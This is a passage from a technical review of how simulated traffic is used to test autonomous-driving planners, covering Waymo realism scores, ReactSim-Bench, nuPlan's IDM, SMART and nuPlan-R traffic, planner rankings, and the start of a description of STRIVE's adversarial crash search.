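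An experiment in Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* supports this suspicion. Cornelisse compared exact copies of recorded drives with copies from which all collisions and departures from the road had been removed. The corrected version scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard at the time, because the recordings contain errors. In 5,000 sampled scenarios, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% included a departure from the road. Cornelisse attributes almost all of the collisions to labelling errors, since the recordings show ordinary driving. A simulated driver that avoids one of these collisions loses points, and collisions and departures from the road together account for half of the total score.

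The score is also insensitive to how often a simulated driver crashes within one rollout. Adding one collision to each of the 32 rollouts reduced the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but adding a collision at every step of a single rollout barely changed it. The timing of a driver's actions also has little effect on the score, because pooling the values discards their order. A driver who brakes at the wrong moment can have the same distribution of accelerations as one who brakes at the right moment.

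Like SimNet's displacement measure, the score can penalise a sensible choice that differs from the real driver's. Chang and colleagues describe a recorded car that turned into a car park. Their simulated driver went straight on and received a low road score, even though it stayed on the road. Using 32 rollouts reduces this problem, since only some need to resemble the real future. But a model can still raise its score by concentrating on the most common behaviour.

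Hwang and colleagues measured variety by how far apart rollouts from the same start were. On a validation set, fine-tuning SMART with CATK raised realism from 0.7807 to 0.7842 but reduced the spread from 0.1655 to 0.1491. They also trained two versions of Flow-ERD, one with a realism score of 0.7876 and a spread of 0.1684, the other with a realism score of 0.7869 and a spread of 0.1828. They submitted the less varied version because the leaderboard does not reward variety. In one of their examples, the more varied version produced rare U-turns, which a tester looking for faults would probably prefer, while SMART's traffic almost always went straight.

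Drivers that collide less can also score lower on realism. In Chang and colleagues' comparison, plain self-play had a collision rate of 0.038 and a realism score of 0.710. CATK collided more often, at 0.06, but scored 0.766 because its movements were more human-like. SPACeR came between them on realism, with 0.741, and had the lowest collision rate, 0.036. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also reports that a fine-tuned SMART model scored higher on realism than self-play drivers despite colliding more.

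For testing a planner, however, the main limitation is that entrants also simulate the ego vehicle. Waymo requires the ego vehicle's model to be separable from the traffic model so that developers could later substitute new driving software, but the score doesn't measure what happens after such a substitution. If the same model controls both cars at a merge, their actions tend to be compatible because they are based on the same training data, but an unfamiliar planner may act differently.

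### How ReactSim-Bench creates a conflict

ReactSim-Bench has 2,636 scenarios taken from nuPlan recordings. In each scenario, the ego vehicle follows a prepared path that differs from the recorded one. The traffic model controls only the other road users and does not receive the ego vehicle's path in advance.

Zhang and colleagues made these paths in four stages. They first selected scenes with other vehicles close enough to be affected. To get varied behaviour, they then ran a learned planner 16 times in each scene, with extra randomness and without giving it the intended route. A program removed paths that stayed too close to the recording, left the road, required impossible movements or created too little interaction. It also removed paths where the ego vehicle drove into a stationary or slow vehicle. Finally, people checked the remaining paths and kept at most one per scene.

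In 937 scenarios, the ego vehicle follows roughly the recorded route at a different speed. In 900, it moves sideways relative to the recording, for example by changing lanes. In the other 799, it heads in a different direction. Simulated drivers cannot do well by repeating the recording, because repeating it leads to a collision with the ego vehicle in 83.46% of these scenarios and to a time to collision below half a second in 98.14%.

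The main measure is the average number of vehicles per scenario that are at fault in a collision with the ego vehicle. The other vehicle counts as at fault if its front hits the ego vehicle, if the ego vehicle has stopped, or if the other vehicle has already left the road. It does not count as at fault if it has stopped or if the ego vehicle hits it from behind. The benchmark also checks whether simulated drivers hit one another, leave the road, drive the wrong way or move in ways a real vehicle could not.

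### Results when the ego vehicle departs from the recording

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on the same nuPlan data and tested each in two ways. In the first, the model controlled every vehicle, as in Waymo's challenge. In the second, the ego vehicle followed its prepared path. MTR, the oldest type of model in the comparison, was designed to predict movements, not to simulate traffic. CTG is an early diffusion model. The table also shows how well each model fitted the recordings in the first test and how often its vehicles in the second accelerated or braked at more than 6 m/s², which the benchmark treats as impossible.

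| Model | Average distance from recording | Motion likelihood | At-fault collisions, model controls ego vehicle | At-fault collisions, prepared ego path | Impossible accelerations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Log replay | – | – | – | 0.9829 | 0.16% |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.2379 | 0.0781 | 0.1457 | 0.64% |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.2721 | 0.2527 | 0.6195 | 10.87% |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.2975 | 0.0819 | 0.2276 | 0.01% |
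| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.3510 | 0.0125 | 0.1419 | 9.74% |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.3645 | 0.0095 | 0.1426 | 10.25% |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.3652 | 0.0099 | 0.1407 | 3.23% |

All six models reacted to some extent. SMART caused 86% fewer at-fault collisions than replay, and even CTG caused 37% fewer. But SMART still averaged 0.1419 collisions per scenario, more than eleven times its average of 0.0125 when it controlled every vehicle. Over 2,636 scenarios, that is about 374 collisions, or roughly one in every seven scenarios, compared with about 33.

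Individual cases suggest why. In one, the ego vehicle joined a main road from a ramp earlier than it had in the recording. TrajTok's driver slowed down in time. CATK's driver braked too little and hit the ego vehicle. CTG's driver also hit it, after continuing much as the real driver had. In another case, a driver controlled by VBD stayed close to the recorded path and collided with the ego vehicle, while SMART's avoided it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models trained to fit recordings may keep following the recorded behaviour after the situation has changed.

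The elevenfold increase comes partly from the model no longer controlling the ego vehicle. The second test is also harder, because Zhang and colleagues chose paths that would cause conflicts. In the first test, the model can keep the ego vehicle close to its recorded path, where there may be no conflict to resolve. Separating the two causes would require a third test in which the ego vehicle followed the recording but the model did not control it. Schofield and colleagues' experiment with TrafficBots came closer to this, and realism still fell in many scenarios.

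### Replanning frequency

A traffic model can plan several steps and carry them out before it processes the scene again. The results above come from models that made a new plan twice a second. In traffic moving at 15 m/s, a simulated driver may therefore travel up to 7.5 m before its plan accounts for the ego vehicle's braking. With one plan per second, the distance is up to 15 m.

Zhang and colleagues found that replanning more than once a second generally reduced collisions, because the simulated drivers responded sooner to the ego vehicle's actual movements. The benefit varied between models, since each new plan can also add to the accumulated error.

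In Waymo's challenge, replanning less often can improve the score. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which realism was better when the model replanned less than once every two seconds. When one model controls everyone, the ego vehicle does what the plan assumes, so replanning helps less. Waymo requires at least one new plan per second to keep entrants from predicting the whole rollout in advance. A developer who adjusts the replanning rate for the leaderboard could produce simulated drivers that respond more slowly to a real planner.

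### Whether realism predicts reactivity

Zhang and colleagues conclude that better realism does not necessarily bring better reactivity, but both of their examples are less clear than they first appear.

CATK fitted the recordings slightly better than SMART but had about two more at-fault collisions with the ego vehicle (376 against 374). This difference is too small to show that CATK reacts worse. It suggests that the fine-tuning did not noticeably improve reactivity, which makes sense if it mainly teaches drivers to return to the recording.

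MTR and CTG differ much more. MTR's road users ended up further from their recorded positions than CTG's and moved less realistically, but they hit the ego vehicle less than a quarter as often. This is good evidence that closeness to a recording is a poor guide to reactivity. But MTR also collided less than CTG when each model controlled every vehicle, so MTR might also have scored better on a realism measure that includes collisions. Zhang and colleagues compare the models' fit using distance and motion likelihood, not Waymo's full weighted score. MTR's low collision count may also be flawed, because 14.29% of its vehicle movements involved impossibly tight steering, compared with 2.51% in replay.

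Across all six models, realism and reactivity are related. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, is 0.77 between motion likelihood and success at avoiding the ego vehicle, and 0.83 between the two collision counts. Six models are too few for a reliable estimate, but the results suggest that realism scores can distinguish weak models from strong ones. The scores are much less useful for choosing among the strongest models, and they do not indicate how often a model will fail when it is run with an unfamiliar planner.

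### Avoiding a collision and reacting like a person

ReactSim-Bench is also limited because its ego vehicle follows a fixed path and never responds to the drivers reacting to it. Real drivers often cooperate to avoid a collision. When two cars are merging, one may slow down slightly and expect the other to move over or speed up. The benchmark's ego vehicle does neither, so a simulated driver that slows down by a reasonable amount can still crash. Some of these collisions would probably not happen if a working planner controlled the ego vehicle.

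The benchmark may also be too generous because, like SimNet's reactivity test, it does not penalise unnecessary caution. Overcautious simulated drivers could score well and still create false confidence in an aggressive planner. The people who checked the scenarios judged that a reasonable driver could avoid the conflict, but nobody measured how many real drivers would have done so or how hard they would have braked.

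*Making the World React Realistically* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison by measuring how simulated drivers react as well as whether they crash. It compares their reactions in 288 scenarios with those of the same vehicles in the recordings. The simulated and recorded values for time to collision at the start of a reaction overlapped by up to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For the strongest acceleration or braking, no existing model exceeded 0.58. World Engine, one of these models, had a median peak of 4.7 m/s², compared with 2.3 m/s² in the recordings.

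This could change the result of a test. A car at 15 m/s needs about 24 m to stop if it brakes steadily at 4.7 m/s², but about 49 m at 2.3 m/s². If a planner pulls out 35 m ahead and stops, a car braking at 4.7 m/s² would stop in time, but one braking at 2.3 m/s² would not. Real drivers can brake harder than 2.3 m/s² in an emergency, so the recorded median is not a limit. But a planner that regularly depends on other drivers braking that hard is likely to have more collisions on the road than in the simulation.

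To test how simulated drivers affect planner scores, Chang and colleagues ran 38 planners in replayed traffic, among CATK drivers and among SPACeR drivers. The SPACeR scores correlated less with the replay scores than the CATK scores did, and in their examples CATK drivers hit the ego vehicle where SPACeR drivers slowed down. Chang and colleagues take the lower correlation as a sign that SPACeR drivers react more realistically. The examples support this, but the correlation alone does not, because erratic drivers would also produce scores that differed from replay.

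## The nuPlan planners tested again with more realistic traffic

A planner's score depends on the simulated drivers around it, and its rank may too. In autumn 2025, two research teams replaced nuPlan's reactive traffic and tested well-known planners again. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) used SMART, the next-token model, and nearly every planner scored lower than before. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) used a diffusion model, and most learned planners scored higher. On a set of difficult scenarios, two of them overtook the leading rule-based planner. The results conflict, although both teams present their traffic as more realistic than nuPlan's own.

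### How nuPlan scores a drive

A closed-loop nuPlan test lasts 15 s, with ten updates per second. The replay mode and the reactive mode, in which the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the other vehicles, use the same score:

scenario score = multipliers × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

Time to collision and comfort each count as 1 if the planner stays within a set limit and 0 otherwise. Progress is the distance the ego vehicle covers along the route, divided by the distance the human driver covered in the recording.

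The multipliers reduce the score to zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, leaves the drivable area, drives more than 6 m against traffic, or makes too little progress. *Shift & Drift* (2026) gives the minimum progress as 20% of the human driver's. Hitting a single object such as a traffic cone halves the score.

Suppose a planner covers 80% of the human's distance, drives smoothly and keeps to the speed limit, but comes too close to another car. Its score is (0 + 5 × 0.8 + 4 + 2) / 16 = 0.625. If it also hits a cone, the score is about 0.31, and if it runs into the other car, the score is 0. Later papers and the tables below multiply these scores by 100.

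The planner is at fault if it hits a stopped vehicle, a vehicle in front, or a vehicle in the next lane while changing lanes. Being hit from behind does not count against it, which removes many of the false alarms in replay. But if a simulated driver stops in front of the ego vehicle for no reason, the collision may still count against the planner.

### Why IDM drivers ignore the next lane

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give the IDM rule for a car's acceleration as

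acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s\* / s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, a its maximum acceleration, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the gap it should keep. The exponent δ determines how quickly the acceleration decreases as the car approaches its target speed.

Take a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 15 m/s, a = 1 m/s², δ = 4 and s\* = 17 m. If the gap is 20 m, the acceleration is

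1 − (10 / 15)⁴ − (17 / 20)² ≈ 1 − 0.20 − 0.72 = 0.08 m/s²

The car holds its speed almost exactly. If another vehicle pulls in 5 m ahead, the last term grows to 11.56 and the acceleration becomes about −10.8 m/s², which is harder braking than an ordinary car can achieve.

The formula contains only one gap, so the simulator has to select which vehicle counts as "ahead". According to Karnchanachari and colleagues, a search for the nearest object often picked out a car in the next lane. They therefore made nuPlan consider only objects inside a strip along the IDM car's path, as wide as the car. A vehicle that is signalling or edging over has no effect until its outline enters the strip. To improve merging, they describe lengthening the outlines of other vehicles in proportion to their speed, so that the IDM car slows a little earlier, though it still follows the centre of its lane and never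 moves aside.

An aggressive planner can take advantage of this. IDM cars don't speed up to close a gap or change lanes into it, and they brake as hard as the formula requires when the ego vehicle cuts in. If the car behind hits the ego vehicle after the lane change, nuPlan does not count the collision as the planner's fault. The same limitation can also hurt a planner. In a junction scenario that Peng and colleagues describe, an IDM car kept strictly to its centre line and drove into the ego vehicle's path.

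Developers can also adapt a planner to IDM traffic. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner called BIBeR that uses a neural network to predict other drivers. The team found that IDM cars were easier to predict by assuming that each keeps its current velocity, so they added a filter based on that assumption for nuPlan's two standard modes. On difficult scenarios in IDM traffic, the filter raised the score from 79.57 to 83.00. It helped even more in replayed traffic, where the score rose from 73.00 to 80.30. Since the replayed movements came from human drivers, the filter's benefit cannot come only from tuning the planner to IDM.

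### PDM-Closed and the first nuPlan challenge

The best-known planner to do well in this traffic is PDM-Closed, which Dauner and colleagues built from IDM itself. It finds the centre line of a lane along the route, then produces 15 paths by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions (the centre line and 1 m to either side). It simulates each path for 4 s, with other road users keeping their current velocity, and chooses the path with the best score on a measure that closely resembles nuPlan's. If the simulation predicts a collision within 2 s, the planner makes an emergency stop.

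PDM-Closed has no learned parts and cannot change lanes. Yet it scored 93 in replay and 92 in IDM traffic on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios of 14 types. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 73 and 72. PDM-Hybrid, a version of PDM-Closed with a learned component that affects only the later part of the plan, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams.

PDM-Closed scored just as well with replayed traffic as with IDM traffic, so its similarity to the IDM traffic does not explain its Val14 result. Dauner and colleagues still warned that IDM traffic was "unrealistically passive" and that replayed vehicles were too aggressive because they ignored the ego vehicle.

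On harder scenarios, the choice between these two modes already changes which planner scores higher. To build Test14-hard, a set of 280 scenarios, its designers ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each type and kept the 20 of each type with the lowest scores. In replay, PDM-Closed scores 65.1 on this set and Diffusion Planner, a neural network trained to imitate human drivers, scores 76.0. In IDM traffic, PDM-Closed leads 75.2 to 69.2. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) still uses these two modes and lists the same figures.

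The designers' choice of scenarios also puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage. They did not make a matching set from the scenarios where Diffusion Planner performs worst, so PDM-Closed's lower score on Test14-hard does not show that it is worse in difficult traffic generally.

### Thirteen planners in SMART traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues trained a small version of SMART on 150,000 nuPlan scenarios and let it control the other vehicles. The model reprocesses the scene every half-second. It always uses the most probable movement instead of drawing one at random, so that the tests are repeatable.

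Two comparisons support the paper's claim that SMART's traffic is more realistic than IDM's. Over 8 s, SMART's vehicles were on average 0.75 m from their recorded positions, compared with 9.60 m for IDM's. On Waymo's 2024 realism measure, SMART scored 0.76 and IDM 0.62. These results are good evidence that SMART is closer to recorded traffic overall. However, they do not directly measure how SMART's vehicles respond to an unfamiliar planner, and the Waymo score comes from published results on Waymo's data, not from the version in nuPlan.

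The study's 14 entries are 13 planners and a replay of the human drive. Imitation planners learn from recordings, and hybrids combine a learned model with rules. CaRL is the only planner that learned by trial and error, which it did in the nuPlan simulator.

| Planner | Type | Val14, replay | Val14, IDM | Val14, SMART | Test14-hard, IDM | Test14-hard, SMART |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Replayed human drive | – | 94 | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |
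| IDM | Rules | 76 | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Hybrid | 93 | 93 | 89 | 76 | 72 |
| GameFormer | Hybrid | 81 | 82 | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| DTPP | Hybrid | 64 | 64 | 62 | 47 | 47 |
| PLUTO | Hybrid | 93 | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
| UrbanDriver | Imitation | 53 | 51 | 43 | 41 | 38 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 59 | 56 | 50 | 43 | 41 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 73 | 70 | 65 | 58 | 51 |
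| PlanTF | Imitation | 85 | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| PDM-Open | Imitation | 50 | 55 | 53 | 37 | 38 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 90 | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| CaRL | Trial and error | 94 | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |

When SMART replaced IDM on Val14, the imitation planners lost 5.2 points on average, the hybrids 3.3 and the two rule-based planners 2. On Test14-hard, the imitation planners lost 2.8 points, the hybrids 4.8 and the rule-based planners 4.5. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that rules help in simple traffic but work less well in complicated interactions.

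The second half of that conclusion is weakly supported, because the average loss of 4.5 points comes from only two planners, IDM, which lost 7, and PDM-Closed, which lost 2. PDM-Closed lost fewer points on the hard set than Diffusion Planner, which lost 5.

On Val14 and Test14-hard, replacing IDM traffic with SMART traffic mainly lowered the planners' scores and changed their order little, although Hagedorn and colleagues, who ran the tests, also write that IDM traffic distorts the rankings. Of the 78 pairs that the 13 planners form, only one clearly changes places on Val14, GC-PGP and PDM-Open. Two do on Test14-hard: Diffusion Planner passes GameFormer, and PlanTF passes the IDM planner. CaRL leads PDM-Closed on Test14-hard by 8 points in SMART traffic, but it already led by 9 in IDM traffic.

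The results varied by type of scenario. When the ego vehicle had to change lanes, the planners scored about 1.5 points higher on average in SMART traffic. SMART's drivers take account of vehicles in other lanes, whereas an IDM planner among IDM cars may collide because neither does. But when the ego vehicle had to follow another car, the average score fell by about 11 points, and PlanTF's fell by almost 35. Real drivers may be harder to follow than IDM cars, which accelerate and brake by a smooth formula. SMART's drivers may also sometimes stop or slow down for no good reason. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

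### Lane changes in dense traffic

The ranking changed much more in a third set of scenarios, from the interPlan benchmark, whose designers altered nuPlan scenarios by hand to make them harder. Hagedorn and colleagues used 30 interPlan scenarios in which the route requires a lane change, ten each in light, medium and dense traffic.

| Planner | Light, IDM | Light, SMART | Medium, IDM | Medium, SMART | Dense, IDM | Dense, SMART |
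|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IDM | 63 | 59 | 62 | 58 | 63 | 53 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 | 62 | 62 | 54 | 62 | 46 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 62 | 62 | 62 | 55 | 61 | 46 |
| GameFormer | 16 | 30 | 47 | 47 | 28 | 37 |
| DTPP | 65 | 58 | 66 | 56 | 73 | 24 |
| PLUTO | 67 | 66 | 42 | 43 | 48 | 37 |
| UrbanDriver | 0 | 0 | 29 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| GC-PGP | 27 | 35 | 17 | 10 | 61 | 0 |
| PlanCNN | 46 | 56 | 68 | 12 | 61 | 0 |
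| PlanTF | 50 | 34 | 41 | 37 | 74 | 42 |
| PDM-Open | 23 | 33 | 21 | 14 | 26 | 0 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 | 21 | 21 | 40 | 16 | 27 |
| CaRL | 63 | 69 | 38 | 49 | 66 | 29 |

In dense traffic, the simple IDM planner moves from fourth place to first when SMART controls the other vehicles. The scores of GC-PGP and PlanCNN fall from 61 to 0 because, in each of the ten scenarios, they either crashed, left the road, drove the wrong way or barely moved. CaRL's score drops from 66 to 29, perhaps because it had trained among IDM cars. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that learned planners fail abruptly once a situation is too different from their training data, while rule-based planners get worse gradually.

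The pattern holds overall, but it has exceptions. Diffusion Planner improved from 16 to 27 in the densest traffic, and PlanTF's score in SMART traffic rose slightly as the traffic became denser. Each column covers only ten scenarios, so one scenario can move a score by 10 points. This could explain some of the odder results, such as PlanTF's 41 in medium and 74 in dense IDM traffic, but not a fall from 61 to 0.

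Although PDM-Closed's score declines gradually, its 46 doesn't show that it can handle a lane change in dense traffic. The planner cannot change lanes, so it stays in its own and collects points for driving there safely. On a real road, missing a turn this way is still much better than forcing its way into traffic where there is no gap.

Distelzweig and colleagues found a clearer reversal in the same 30 scenarios when they compared BIBeR, without its filter, with SPDM. SPDM is an extension of PDM-Closed that can change lanes but predicts that other vehicles will keep their velocity. BIBeR predicts that other drivers will respond to the ego vehicle, which helps only if they do. SPDM scored higher in IDM traffic, by 84.07 to 81.17, but BIBeR scored higher in SMART traffic, by 70.03 to 63.40.

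### The results of nuPlan-R

Peng and colleagues base their traffic on Nexus, a diffusion model that can revise its plan as the scene changes. They use each vehicle's distance, relative speed and direction to calculate a score for how strongly it is likely to interact with the ego vehicle. Nexus controls only the vehicles with the highest scores, and the others repeat their recorded movements. The model also receives information about each vehicle's goal.

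To check the traffic, Peng and colleagues let Diffusion Planner drive the ego vehicle for 8 s in the Test14-hard scenarios. Traffic from a diffusion model that generated all movements in advance, without updating them frame by frame, collided with the ego vehicle in 8.92% of cases, compared with 1.45% for nuPlan-R's reactive traffic. They attribute the difference to the missing updates, but replayed traffic is not updated either, and its collision rate was only 1.53%. The model that planned in advance also left the road more than twice as often as the recorded vehicles, so its movements were poor in other ways.

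The low rate for replay suggests that Diffusion Planner stayed close enough to the human's path to avoid most conflicts. In ReactSim-Bench, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues chose ego paths that produced a collision in most replayed scenarios. The difference between 1.45% and 1.53% is therefore weak evidence of how nuPlan-R's drivers respond to a planner that behaves unexpectedly.

*AutoWorld* (2026), which presents a competing traffic model, gives much worse results for Nexus. When Nexus controlled all the other vehicles in nuPlan, the collision rate with the ego vehicle was 34.51 for a rule-based planner and 38.29 for a learned one. Peng and colleagues measured 1.75% for Nexus. The gap is so large that the two teams probably counted collisions or set up the model differently, but it is still a reason not to treat the low rate as established for this kind of traffic.

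The table shows how the planners' scores changed. "Random" is a set of randomly chosen scenarios of the same 14 types. The last two columns show the share of hard scenarios in nuPlan-R in which the planner scored above zero and the share in which every core measure was above half its maximum.

| Planner | Random, IDM | Random, nuPlan-R | Hard, IDM | Hard, nuPlan-R | Above zero | All measures above half |
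|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Replayed human drive | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 | 91.54% | 78.67% |
| IDM | 72.42 | 70.75 | 62.26 | 57.49 | 67.66% | 43.49% |
| PDM-Closed | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 | 80.88% | 46.69% |
| PDM-Hybrid | 91.29 | 90.48 | 76.07 | 67.44 | 80.15% | 47.06% |
| GC-PGP | 56.46 | 59.79 | 42.80 | 46.13 | 55.51% | 29.78% |
| UrbanDriver | 60.92 | 66.19 | 49.06 | 55.71 | 65.07% | 40.81% |
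| RasterModel | 68.64 | 66.28 | 52.44 | 51.12 | 58.09% | 36.40% |
| PlanTF | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 | 79.41% | 67.28% |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 | 84.19% | 64.70% |

Four of the five learned planners improved on both sets, while the rule-based planners and PDM-Hybrid got worse. On the hard set, PDM-Closed fell from 75.19 to 67.33 and PlanTF rose from 60.34 to 73.41, overtaking it. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from the simplicity of IDM traffic and that nuPlan-R measures more fairly how well planners interact.

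PDM-Closed still came first on the random set. On the hard set, it avoided a score of zero slightly more often than PlanTF, in 80.88% of scenarios against 79.41%. PlanTF overtook PDM-Closed there because it scored better on measures such as comfort, progress and time to collision in the scenarios that neither planner failed outright. PlanTF's higher score on the hard set is therefore not evidence that it crashes less.

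### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between the planners or the scoring cannot explain much of the disagreement, because the two studies report nearly the same scores in IDM traffic on the hard set: 76 and 75.19 for PDM-Closed, 59 and 60.34 for PlanTF, 68 and 68.83 for Diffusion Planner, and 69 and 68.80 for the replayed human drive. The results diverge only after each team replaces that traffic.

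A comparison with pure replay reveals more. The replay and SMART scores below come from Distelzweig and colleagues, and the IDM and nuPlan-R scores from Peng and colleagues. The SMART scores do not independently confirm the earlier study, because the two papers share an author and use the same traffic.

| Planner, Test14-hard | Replay | nuPlan-R | IDM | SMART |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Diffusion Planner | 75.99 | 75.70 | 68.83 | 63.09 |
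| PlanTF | 69.70 | 73.41 | 60.34 | 57.50 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 65.99 | 67.44 | 76.07 | 72.15 |
| PDM-Closed | 65.08 | 67.33 | 75.19 | 73.99 |
| UrbanDriver | 50.40 | 55.71 | 49.06 | 38.38 |
| GC-PGP | 43.22 | 46.13 | 42.80 | 40.96 |

The six planners rank in the same order in nuPlan-R as in replay. Their nuPlan-R scores differ from their replay scores by 2.7 points on average, and from their IDM scores by 7.7. So the reversal in nuPlan-R is largely a return to the replay ranking. SMART's ranking is closer to IDM's.

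The design of nuPlan-R is a likely reason. Some of its vehicles repeat the recording, and if the others' goals also come from the recording, they will tend to return to their recorded paths. This traffic favors planners that stay near the human driver's path, as imitation planners learn to do. A planner that drives well but differently, such as PDM-Closed, would meet more vehicles that do not adjust to it.

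The replayed human drive fits this explanation. On the hard set, it scores 85.85 in nuPlan-R but only 68.80 in IDM traffic. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop on Val14, where the human drive's collision score fell from 98.8 with replayed traffic to 85.6 with IDM. The human's driving was identical in both cases, so the extra collisions came from the traffic. This is a fair criticism of IDM, since the real drivers did not get in the human's way. But a replayed drive cannot respond to other road users, so it scores best when the traffic repeats the recording exactly. Its high score in nuPlan-R is good evidence that the traffic stays close to the recording, but much weaker evidence that the traffic reacts well when a planner drives differently from the human.

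Imitation planners may depend on recorded traffic in another way. Jaeger and colleagues report that PlanTF's progress score fell from 90.7 to 77.2 when IDM traffic replaced replayed traffic, although its collision score improved slightly. They suggest that imitation planners struggle to adapt because they trained on replayed traffic. Slower traffic cannot be the whole reason, because PDM-Closed made nearly as much progress as before. Like the planner in the SimNet experiment, PlanTF might take cues from the recorded movements of nearby cars, but nobody has tested this.

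The scoring may add to the effect. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, compared their own planner with the replayed human in 150 Waymo scenarios. Their planner scored almost the same as the human on 16 safety and traffic rules, but about 10 percentage points lower on two rules that measured closeness to the recording. They argue that such measures partly explain the results of both nuPlan studies. In nuPlan, the progress score depends on how far the human drove. If the human covered 100 m but a simulated queue leaves room for only 60 m, a planner loses 12.5 points without making a mistake. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it in nuPlan with either kind of learned traffic, so the size of the effect is unknown.

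These results do not show that testing in SMART traffic ranks the planners correctly. Better realism scores did not guarantee better reactions in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so planners may have lost some points in SMART traffic because the traffic reacted unrealistically. Always choosing the most probable movement also removes the less common behaviour that a planner would meet on the road.

One could test the explanation directly by running nuPlan-R again with its diffusion model controlling every vehicle and without any information about goals. If PDM-Closed then moved back ahead of PlanTF, closeness to the recording would be the main cause. It would still be unclear which planner drives better, because neither team compared its ranking with results from a road or track. Planner developers have kept using the older modes. *Mosaic* (2026), for example, reports scores in replay and IDM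 traffic.

The most useful results for choosing a planner now are those that do not depend on the traffic. Of the 15 possible pairs of the six planners in the last table, nine keep the same order in all four kinds of traffic. Diffusion Planner always beats PlanTF, and the top four planners always beat UrbanDriver and GC-PGP. The order of PDM-Closed and the two strongest imitation planners changes with the traffic model, so a claim that one of them is better in difficult traffic needs evidence from outside these simulators.

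## STRIVE and other methods that search for crashes

The nuPlan studies let the traffic run and scored whatever happened. A developer looking for faults can instead choose traffic that makes the planner fail. Such an adversarial scenario is useful only if it is possible and a competent driver could avoid the crash. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presented STRIVE, a method that aims to meet both conditions. It alters a recorded scene until a given planner crashes, then looks for a way of driving that would have avoided the crash.

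### How STRIVE turns a recorded scene into a crash

STRIVE starts from 8 s of traffic from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. It keeps the first 2 s unchanged and searches for new movements of the other vehicles in the remaining 6 s. Changing these movements directly could easily produce absurd traffic, so STRIVE changes the inputs of a learned traffic model instead.

The model is a *conditional variational autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to compress each vehicle's future movement into a short list of numbers, called a *latent vector*, and to turn the list back into movement. One part of the network, the *prior*, uses the map and the first 2 s to estimate how likely each latent vector is. For example, a vector that produces a U-turn might be less likely than one that keeps the vehicle in its lane. Another part, the *decoder*, converts the vectors of all vehicles into accelerations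 and turning movements, one step at a time, so that each vehicle's movement depends on the others'. A simple formula for how a car steers then gives the positions, so even an unlikely vector produces movement that a car could roughly follow.

The search adjusts the latent vectors of all the other vehicles at once to reduce a total cost with four terms:

cost = crash term + plausibility term + starting-point term + side-effect term

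The *crash term* draws vehicles towards the ego vehicle. If dᵢₜ is the distance between vehicle i and the ego vehicle at time t, the term is

Σᵢ Σₜ δᵢₜ × dᵢₜ², where δᵢₜ = exp(−dᵢₜ) / (the sum of exp(−d) over all vehicles and times)

The weights δ are largest for the vehicle that comes closest to the ego vehicle. Suppose only two encounters matter: car A comes within 2 m of the ego vehicle and car B within 5 m. Their weights are e⁻² and e⁻⁵, each divided by their sum, or about 0.95 and 0.05. The search therefore concentrates on car A, and nobody has to choose the *adversary* (the vehicle that causes the crash) in advance.

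The *plausibility term* penalises unlikely latent vectors. For N vehicles, it is

−(1/N) Σᵢ γᵢ × log p(zᵢ), where γᵢ = 1 − Σₜ δᵢₜ

Here zᵢ is the latent vector of vehicle i and p(zᵢ) is its probability under the prior. The *starting-point term* penalises vectors that move far from those of the recorded scene, using the same weights γ. The *side-effect term* penalises the other vehicles for hitting one another or leaving the road.

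In the example, γ is about 0.05 for car A and 0.95 for car B, so the car about to cause the crash is almost exempt from the plausibility penalty. Rempe and colleagues chose this weighting because the recordings contain no collisions, and a strong penalty made it hard for any vehicle to cause one. The traffic model therefore restrains the bystanders much more than the adversary, which still has to move like a car but may do something that very few drivers would.

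To improve the scene, the search needs to know how a small change in each latent vector would change the cost. Software can calculate this for a neural network, but many planners are ordinary programs that do not allow such a calculation. STRIVE therefore includes a stand-in for the planner. The traffic model gives the ego vehicle a latent vector of its own, and after each run of the real planner the search adjusts this vector to reduce

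(distance between the stand-in's path and the planner's path)² − α × log p(z of the stand-in)

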